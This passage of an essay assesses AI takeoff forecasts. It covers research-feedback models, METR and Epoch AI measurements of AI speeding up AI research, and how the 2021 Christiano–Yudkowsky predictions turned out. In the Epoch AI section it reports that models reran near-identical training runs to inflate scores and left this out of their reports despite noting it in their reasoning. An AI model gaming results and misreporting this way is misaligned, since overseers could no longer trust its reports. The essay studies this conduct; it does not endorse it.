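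Christiano can use the same formula to reply that if k rises gradually, people will see AI multiply their work tenfold before k passes the threshold. But the length of that warning depends on how fast k rises, and at the first nuclear pile it was only an hour. Yudkowsky can also argue that a new design might raise k from 0.5 to 1.1 in one step.

### Returns to research

Both men's pictures leave out the possibility that research gets harder. Economists include it with a number, here called r, for how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that software twice as efficient does twice as much research. The next doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one, and takes this many times as long:

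2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns to research | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fourth doubling | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research never gets harder | 50% | 0.75 months | 12 months |
| r = 2 | 71% | 2.1 months | 20 months |
| r = 1.25 | 87% | 4 months | 46 months |
| r = 1 | 100% | 6 months | no limit |
| r = 0.5 | 200% | 48 months | no limit |

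Christiano's sequence, the first row, assumes that new ideas are as easy to find after a thousandfold improvement as before it. With more realistic returns, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, the same kind of threshold as k = 1 in a chain reaction. It's hard to tell early on which side of 1 r falls. Even the fourth doubling takes four months at r = 1.25 and six months at r = 1, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide.

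Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product, ten times as much AI labor on the same chips gives only 3.2 times as much effort. Acceleration then requires r above 2. At r = 1.25, each doubling would take 23 percent more time than the last instead of 13 percent less.

Better algorithms partly relax this limit, because they let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. But if most algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, small experiments may not reveal the most important ideas. Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much hardware matters. Yudkowsky guessed that doubling hardware would bring AGI only about three months closer, while Christiano thought it was worth about a year of software progress. Yudkowsky also expected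 software to matter increasingly as AGI approached. If he is right, a chip shortage would do little to slow the final stage before AGI.

In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. That corresponds to a multiplication factor k of 0.1 to 0.2, so AI would add only 11 to 25 percent to what people achieve. Naam expects very rapid progress anyway. He also says better data are needed and that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

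### Models of takeoff

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added this feedback to Cotra's forecast, using the training requirement from her biological anchors. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson divided hardware and software research into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks and AI that can do all of them.

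That gap matters because automation speeds up research most near the end. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. Automating 20 percent of the work makes research 1.25 times as fast, automating 50 percent makes it 2 times as fast, and automating 90 percent makes it 10 times as fast. If going from 20 to 100 percent takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, the transition takes 3.9 years before counting any help from AI. Davidson gave about even odds that it would take less than three years.

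Anyone who rejects the comparison with the brain has to reject the model's dates, both the original 2043 and the 2030 based on Epoch AI's growth rates. They can still use the rest of the model, since the feedback works the same way whatever the threshold.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the feedback loop famous. In it, a fictional company's AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50 percent in early 2026. Progress becomes 3 times as fast as it would be without AI in January 2027, 4 times as fast in March, when AI becomes a superhuman coder, and 50 times as fast by September. Superintelligence follows by the end of the year. When the scenario came out, the median forecast of its lead author, Kokotajlo, was slightly later, at 2028.

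The forecast behind the scenario gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that such a curve gives an early date almost regardless of the evidence. If the next doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in 45 months, whether it is now one second or one day. The objection is strong, although the forecasters had other reasons to expect acceleration.

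In December 2025, the group replaced this forecast with a model of the AI research process. Its main inputs are coding labor, compute for experiments and "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, AI first automates coding and later matches the best researchers' taste. The new forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later than the old one, mainly because the group expected AI to help less with research before that point. The group moved its dates earlier during 2026, largely because AI seemed to be helping more.

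One reader suggested that researchers who no longer have to write code can run more experiments, and so develop research taste faster than the new model allows. Another objected that the model relies on tasks much longer than the roughly 16 hours METR can measure. The forecasters answered that they assume a hypothetical extended test, and that one of them sets his personal dates later than the model's in case data run short. The assumption about the extended test is explicit, but no one can yet check it.

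### Do developers work faster with AI?

METR's 2025 trial found that experienced software developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the trial's summary. The 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

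The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. Their misjudgment of their own speed is more likely to apply to newer models too. They believed that tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer models. METR (2026) reported in February that these models probably do speed developers up, but that the method had become unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial would underestimate the benefit.

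Researchers have therefore had to rely more on what people say. In July, METR (2026) listed self-reported productivity gains of about 4 times from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview and about 2 times from its own research, and advised great caution about both. By October, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier. The answers came from informal polls on Slack, and METR considered them very weak evidence.

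### Lines of code and shares of work

Anthropic reported in a June 2026 paper that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code by May 2026, up from a few percent before early 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic put Claude's share at over 90 percent for September and daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

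A company could produce 45 times as much code without doing research 45 times as fast. When code takes less effort to produce, people ask for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. AI may also write longer programs for the same job, and somebody still has to check the code.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the code figures are still informative. He calculates that, on standard economic assumptions, merging eight times as much code makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. In a simple model of this kind, an eightfold increase in code multiplies a researcher's output by 8^s, where s is the share of the work that is coding. Output doubles if s is one third, and grows to about 2.8 times its original level if s is one half.

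Others at METR disagree with Kwa. The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of everything else. If every experiment needed fixed amounts of code and thought, and coding and thinking had each taken half of a researcher's time, then researchers could at most double their number of experiments once coding took no time. They would have no use for more than twice as much code. They produce far more than that, so either the limit isn't so strict or much of the extra code is of little use.

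The share of research that AI leads is closer to what forecasters want to know. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the 26 percent may consist mostly of the parts that were easiest to hand over. Even if AI did that share instantly, research would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

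AI could write 90 percent of researchers' code and speed up AI progress by only about 12 percent. Suppose researchers spend 40 percent of their time writing code, and AI does 90 percent of that work instantly. Their work then takes 0.64 times as long, which makes them 1.56 times as fast. If labor and compute matter equally, algorithms improve √1.56, or 1.25, times as fast. If better algorithms provide half of all AI progress and larger training runs provide the rest, AI as a whole improves 1.125 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast make AI progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

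OpenAI's *Research acceleration* distinguishes between the inputs to research, the research process, and the resulting improvements in models. The company's usage data measure inputs. In October, the median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI warned earlier in the year that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own" (quoted in Zvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*).

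One of OpenAI's survey questions comes closer to measuring the benefit by asking researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the remaining 60 percent would produce as much with the agents as the whole team would without them, so the agents make each person 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, times as productive. The answer is hypothetical, but people may think harder about losing colleagues than about how productive they feel.

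### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 people, and studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

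Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the benchmark index behind this estimate showed a 1.9-fold acceleration, but that other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less specialized for benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration isn't real.

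METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI had found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of AI ability, seemingly because of reasoning models. A new training method can speed up progress even if AI did none of the research.

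METR's two central figures, a doubling in the pace of progress and an 80% share of that increase due to AI, give a rough estimate of how much AI speeds up progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress about 1.67 times as fast (2 / 1.2). Applying the same 80% share to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times gives a speedup of about 1.2 to 2.1 times.

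Taken literally, these numbers would already put Anthropic at Christiano's crossover point if AI and people could each do the work without the other, as his simple model assumes. If larger training runs account for 0.5 of the 1.2, people contribute 0.7, slightly less than AI's 0.8. METR heard, however, that AI mostly assists people. Progress would fall by 40 percent without AI, but it might nearly stop without people. The gradual speed-up fits Christiano's expectation that AI and people would complement each other. His expectation about the size of the industry looks less accurate, since data-center spending is still only about 2.5 percent of American output.

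The result surprised many specialists. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Thezvi also says the result came several months earlier than *AI 2027* projected. The scenario's threefold speed-up in January 2027 applies only to algorithmic progress, so it would roughly double overall progress if algorithms provide half of it. METR found about the same overall speed-up in October 2026.

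Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate, but readers have to trust their judgment.

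The uncertainty also makes any sharp threshold hard to apply. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. With an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that July's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

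Forecasters also need to know whether the speed-up will keep growing. Progress that stays at twice the old pace halves the time left to reach any milestone, but it doesn't keep accelerating. METR saw no major bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### Research without people

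A self-sustaining loop would require AI to do whole research projects, including coming up with the ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this in October 2026. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after its main training phase. It compared the results with a recent method, invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen that method.

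On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. This fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI counted only permitted changes and corrected for the fact that Sol's method made training slower. Even that 15 percent seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary at random, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. The models' reasoning included the point that this would inflate their results, but their reports mentioned it barely or not at all. People would therefore have to check everything an AI researcher like this produced, which uses up some of the time it saves.

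Newer models had probably seen the human method in training but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the original paper. These models lacked the skill to carry out the research, as well as ideas.

The test covers only one invention, and it compares AI with a human attempt that succeeded. Most human attempts to invent a training method fail, and those failures go unpublished, so a typical researcher with the same budget might not have done much better. Epoch AI notes that recent models score far higher than models from a year earlier would have. Repeated tests with several inventions would make a good indicator of the crossover point.

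A July 2026 study, described in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, found similar weaknesses. Agents spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they kept pursuing ideas that weren't working and spent less than half of their budget. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers may have been harsh on rival answers to their own questions.

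The source of the ideas behind OpenAI's new models fits this pattern, though that may be changing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers responsible for the main training phase of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. Two months later, some researchers working on GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

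AI can therefore double a company's pace of research even if it can't do research on its own, because people still supply the judgment. How much further the pace can rise depends on how long AI needs people for this. If judgment and new ideas make up a fifth of the work and AI never learns to supply them, research can go at most five times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

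## What the 2021 forecasters predicted and how it turned out

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky spent hours looking for something to bet on and settled on only one proper bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Yudkowsky won the bet in 2025. Both men also said a good deal in passing about what AI would look like over the next few years, and much of that can now be checked.

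### Why there were so few bets

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, language model revenue, wages and robotics, and he let Yudkowsky choose the topic. Yudkowsky rarely chose one, partly because he also forecasts the near future by extending current trends, so his forecast for the next three years of a smooth graph would usually match any experienced forecaster's. "I don't think I know numbers," he said when Christiano suggested betting on quantities.

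In a later discussion that MIRI hosted, Christiano wrote that he has a broad distribution over possible futures, which lets him answer many more questions than Yudkowsky is willing to. It's reasonable for Yudkowsky to say that most of the future is hard to predict, but he also said that events keep surprising people who think like Christiano. Christiano replied that if their forecasts agree right up to the end, nothing before then can count in Yudkowsky's favor.

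Christiano and Yudkowsky didn't settle terms for a bet on fast economic growth either. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a February 2022 post, Christiano gave more than a 25 percent chance that automation would make the economy grow by over 10 percent a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky would win if the end came too quickly for that, for example if growth jumped from less than 10 percent one year to 50 percent the next, but he could still collect only near the end.

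A single surprising advance does little to settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky expects some trends to break upward but doesn't know which ones, and said he couldn't have picked out Go in 2015. He wanted to bet at long odds on breaks across a large set of trends. Christiano wouldn't offer long odds, because he also expects some trends to break, especially where few people are working. Yudkowsky conceded a point when EfficientZero turned out to be a smaller advance than he first thought, but one big jump wouldn't have refuted Christiano.

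Cotra suggested betting on MATH, a collection of competition math problems for testing AI, or on six benchmarks at once. Yudkowsky first wanted to be sure that Christiano's forecast differed from the default he would use himself. Cotra also asked whether coding models would double programmers' productivity before the end, and whether good researchers would earn $20 million a year, but neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano gave a number.

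Yudkowsky and Christiano weren't good at guessing each other's forecasts. Yudkowsky listed three events that he thought fitted Christiano's view of the future better than his own: world output doubling in four years, ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano stood by the first. He didn't expect many ordinary programmers ever to earn that much, and he thought the dangers of AI would arrive before a $10 trillion model did.

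Cotra made a similar mistake on September 21, when she described Yudkowsky's view as ">2/3 doom by 2030", which would have been the boldest dated forecast in the debates. Two months later, Rob Bensinger added a note to the transcript explaining that Yudkowsky had never predicted this and that the figure came from a misunderstanding of something he had said, so the forecast shouldn't count for or against him.

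Near the end of that day's discussion, Yudkowsky proposed that they talk about where AI was going and have someone review what they said three years later. A prediction that the other person had endorsed wouldn't count as evidence for one view over the other. This sensible rule excludes much of their discussion.

### The Olympiad bet

The bet grew out of a comment thread in November 2021. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised by a run of headlines about AI proving theorems in 2023, followed by a gold medal at the IMO in 2024. Christiano put the chance for 2024 at about 1 percent, and at first gave less than 4 percent for the end of 2025. He then looked at past contests and saw that a gold medal usually requires solving five of the six problems, but that four are enough in some years, and that some years have several problems that suit machines. He raised his figure to 8 percent, while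 Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano explained that the question was whether an AI built before the IMO could win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. He separately gave an AI less than a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem in any of those years. To avoid arguments about which problem was hardest, he defined it as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangements). In those cases, it would be problem 3.

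The stake was credibility, measured in bits. One bit doubles the weight that an observer gives one forecaster relative to the other:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If no AI did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84) = 0.13 bits.

Christiano first wrote that an observer who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if Yudkowsky won. He withdrew this as a rule for other people because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought hard about the question.

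He also said in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50. Given an 8 percent chance of gold, these numbers imply that a failure should lower the two probabilities only to about 24 and 28 percent. But he warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether crowded fields improve smoothly, since theorem proving had attracted little money and had no trend to extrapolate.

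In July 2024, DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring one point short of gold. They took up to three days on some problems, far longer than the contest allows. They solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. Under Christiano's rule, however, the hardest problem that year was problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The systems failed to solve problem 3, so the result did not count against his second claim.

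A year later, OpenAI announced a gold-level result from an experimental language model. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's description of the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind reported the same score, 35 points out of 42. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, a combinatorics problem.

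One reader at first doubted that OpenAI's result met the terms. The deadline was also unclear, because the two men had sometimes said "end of 2025" and sometimes meant before that year's contest, as Christiano noted in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He worried that after a long delay, developers might have adjusted a system to the problems, but OpenAI announced its result within days. The market resolved to "yes", and according to a reader's comment, Christiano confirmed the outcome.

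He was therefore wrong about gold and right about the hardest problem. In 2022, a former IMO medalist had told him that his probabilities for the two were too close together, because specialized programs could score points on geometry and algebra without being able to solve the hardest combinatorics problems. The results roughly fit that pattern, although the 2025 winners were general language models rather than specialized programs.

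Christiano had planned to treat a gold medal as evidence for a fast takeoff, because he thought it would show that progress depended more on engineering effort and social factors than on smoothly scaling up machine learning. OpenAI credited its result to general methods instead of a system specialized for the contest. Success with general methods supports earlier dates for powerful AI, but it gives less reason to expect a fast takeoff than success with a specialized program would have.

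In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had earned perfect scores on that year's contest. That means AI had solved the hardest problem, one year after Christiano's deadline.

### Other forecasts about mathematics

Many people underestimated AI at mathematics more than Christiano did. In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts made and debated forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered nearly the same question about AI winning IMO gold by 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus and traders on Manifold, a play-money market, also estimated the probability.

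| Forecaster | Date | Probability of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | at least 16% |
| Metaculus | November 2021 | about 8% |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% |
| Manifold traders | February 2022 | 40–58% |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 2.3% |

The Manifold price was the most accurate of these forecasts, but it's hard to give it much credit because one trader moved it from 58 to 40 percent. Metaculus's figure may be low because its question also required the developers to release their system publicly. The superforecasters did worst, giving the actual outcome about a seventh of the probability Yudkowsky gave it, even though they answered later and had seen more progress.

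Christiano and Yudkowsky had both treated superforecasters' estimates as the sensible default. Christiano said he would beat them on most questions about machine learning, and he did on the Olympiad question. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee Sedol in 2016, and that he had gone along with them. Both men could have won on the Olympiad question by betting against the superforecasters instead of each other.

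The forecasts for MATH turned out wrong sooner. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to collect them. The best model at the time answered about 7 percent of the problems correctly. The median forecast was about 13 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. A Google model reached 50 percent in June 2022, about three years early. A commenter on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* cited this result as a sign that the Olympiad might also fall early.

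Cotra offered Yudkowsky a bet on MATH a month after Steinhardt commissioned those forecasts. Yudkowsky would have won easily within a year if he had taken the bet and Christiano's number had been anywhere near Hypermind's. But Christiano never gave a number. He said he would look at how scores rose with model size and then guess how much developers would scale up.

The tournament's participants still underestimated progress on MATH in 2022, after that jump. The experts gave a 21 percent chance to the score that AI had reached by mid-2025, and the superforecasters gave it 9 percent. The institute's review found the same pattern on two tests of language understanding. Bad luck is unlikely to explain all of these misses, although results on related tests aren't independent. People who extrapolate from slow progress tend to miss an acceleration, and all of these forecasts came shortly before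 one.

### Scoring the other statements

Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. He thought revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might quickly reach somewhere under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two.

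The improvement was gradual enough to fit Christiano's description. Assistants went from completing lines of code to carrying out whole projects over about five years, and their effect on developers' speed was still in doubt in 2025. But he badly underestimated revenue. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2022 gives $80 million in 2025. By the end of that year, about six months after its general release, Anthropic's Claude Code alone had reached an annualized revenue of $1 billion.

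Whether Claude Code's revenue growth counts as a jump depends on whether one looks at that product alone or at all coding assistants. Claude Code's revenue rose quickly from zero, but revenue from coding assistants as a whole had been growing for years. Christiano had said that he would be surprised by big jumps in value, and Yudkowsky had said that if he bet on a jump in income anywhere, it would be on something like Codex. The outcome is not a clear win for either.

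Christiano thought Nvidia was selling its AI chips at about ten times their cost and that "nvidia can't maintain that markup". He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and suggested TSMC, which manufactures the chips, as a comparison. By late October 2025, Nvidia's share price was about nine times as high as in September 2021, and TSMC's was about two and a half times as high. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, had risen from about 65 to about 75 percent.

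This was Christiano's clearest mistake. He had set no date for the markup to shrink, so it may still shrink, but anyone who had followed his advice would have missed most of the gain. Yudkowsky had remarked that such a durable lead didn't seem to fit Christiano's view that competitors soon catch up. But Yudkowsky declined to make his own forecast, so he can't take credit for the result.

Yudkowsky asked whether machine translation would let him hire an artist who spoke no English in 2024 and talk with them almost seamlessly. Christiano's median forecast was that "you can get good real-time translations", about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person could type at full speed. He thought spoken translation would probably exist too, but not as part of ordinary video calls. This was close to what happened. OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation in May 2024, and Google added it to its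 video calls a year later.

His business forecast was less accurate. He guessed that the whole field would earn tens of millions of dollars a year, but investors valued one translation company, DeepL, at $2 billion in 2024. Yudkowsky had also expected translation to be good but not very profitable, so by their own rule the forecast doesn't distinguish between them.

**Self-driving cars.** Christiano gave a "1/3 chance tesla has FSD in 2024", meaning full self-driving. If Tesla didn't, he gave a 10 percent chance that Waymo would have spread to about half of the big American cities. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed an attentive driver, and Waymo was open to the public in only a few cities. Christiano had made a respectable forecast, giving this combination a 60 percent chance (2/3 × 0.9). Yudkowsky asked the question but gave no probabilities.

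Yudkowsky said in advance that once spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, an outside observer should start to think that events were "looking at least a little like the Paulverse", his name for the world as Christiano described it. He thought spending that approached $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own. Christiano estimated that the whole effort of building transformative AI, including chips and data centers, would cost about $10 trillion, though he gave that number only after seeing Yudkowsky mention it.

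Spending has passed the lower mark of $50 billion. Five American companies expect their capital spending to average about $150 billion each in 2026. Not all of this is for AI, and a data center that serves customers isn't quite an AGI project, but even a third of that average would reach the mark. Nobody is close to spending $10 trillion on one project.

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on, and both expected that later models would. Yudkowsky thought this would take "a big architectural innovation, not Stack More Layers". Christiano thought it would be enough to add layers and perhaps change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

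Reasoning models can be evidence for either forecaster. They support Christiano's view because they are still transformers. Developers changed the training to reward reaching a correct answer instead of predicting the next word, which is very close to the change in loss function he had allowed for.

Yudkowsky's case comes from a list of hypothetical changes that Christiano asked him to rate. One, which Yudkowsky said sounded large, was to have the model take random internal actions and use reinforcement learning to reward those that led to success. Reasoning models are trained in a similar way, by sampling chains of thought and rewarding the ones that work. Yudkowsky also said that letting a model read 100 times as much text at once would be "more of a game-changer". GPT-3 could read about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at once, and some models of 2025 could read a million.

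Christiano pointed out at the time that big changes by this standard were already happening more than once a year. He suggested asking instead whether new models stay near the existing trend, with each change worth perhaps 10 to 100 times more computing power, or become radically better. The estimated gain from early reasoning models, equivalent to ten times the training computation, is at the bottom of his range. I think his test is fairer, and it favors him. But the labs publish little about how their newest models work, so outsiders can't tell how much of the later progress came from ideas Yudkowsky would have called large.

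Christiano also made a much bolder claim, that GPT-5 would be able to improve itself to overwhelming power if asked, though it would take a long time. OpenAI released a model of that name in August 2025. When Epoch AI asked later and stronger models to invent a training method, the models fell well short of what people had done. The claim is hard to disprove because "a long time" is vague, but the evidence so far is against it.

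### Which outcomes separate the two views

Yudkowsky made one general near-term prediction of his own, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it. Progress in mathematics fits this well. AI took about three years to go from half marks on MATH to an Olympiad gold medal, and one more year to get a perfect score, while chess programs took decades to cover a comparable range. But Christiano had also said that such transitions would take years instead of decades, so Yudkowsky gets little credit for this prediction.

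| Outcome | Which view it favors |
|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | Yudkowsky's, by a factor of 2 |
| AI spending far above $50 billion | Christiano's, by a factor of about 2 |
| Gains from reasoning models | Christiano's, if measured by their size |
| Coding assistants | Christiano's on gradual improvement; neither on revenue |
| Nvidia's markup | Neither, though Christiano was wrong |
| Translation and self-driving cars | Neither |

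The factor for spending is a rough interpolation from Yudkowsky's own numbers. If the evidence is neutral at $50 billion and favors Christiano by 20 to 1 at $10 trillion, and if it rises evenly on a logarithmic scale in between, then at $150 billion it favors him by:

20^(log(3) / log(200)) = 1.9

The evidence from AI spending almost exactly cancels the bit of evidence that Yudkowsky won on the Olympiad. Someone who trusted the two men equally in 2021 has little reason to favor either now on these two results alone. The results bear on different questions, though. The gold medal is mostly evidence that AI is arriving sooner than Christiano thought, while the spending is mostly evidence that it is arriving through a large, visible industry, as he expected.

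### What would change forecasters' minds

Christiano and Yudkowsky's difficulty in finding useful bets seems to be common. The Forecasting Research Institute studied it in 2023 by bringing together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks arguing and looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

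The participants were forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not when AGI would arrive. The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent among the worried participants and rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent among the skeptics. The institute didn't think the two sides had simply misunderstood each other, since each could explain the other's arguments.

The best near-term crux they found was whether METR or a similar group would report, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

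Part of the reason is that two people can update correctly on the same evidence and end up further apart in percentage points. Suppose both groups agree that a discovery is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. By Bayes' rule, the discovery raises the skeptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.12 to 0.36 percent and the worried person's from 20 to 43 percent. A question can bring the groups together only if they interpret its answer differently, or if the answer is so much more likely on one view that it outweighs their starting probabilities.

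Most of the disagreement was about later decades, so questions that resolve by 2030 can't do much to settle it. The skeptics thought that powerful AI would take longer to arrive and that people would have time to respond to problems. When the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' estimates were much closer, at 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the worried participants.

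The institute's review of the 2022 tournament found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw, so track records don't settle the disagreement about that risk either.
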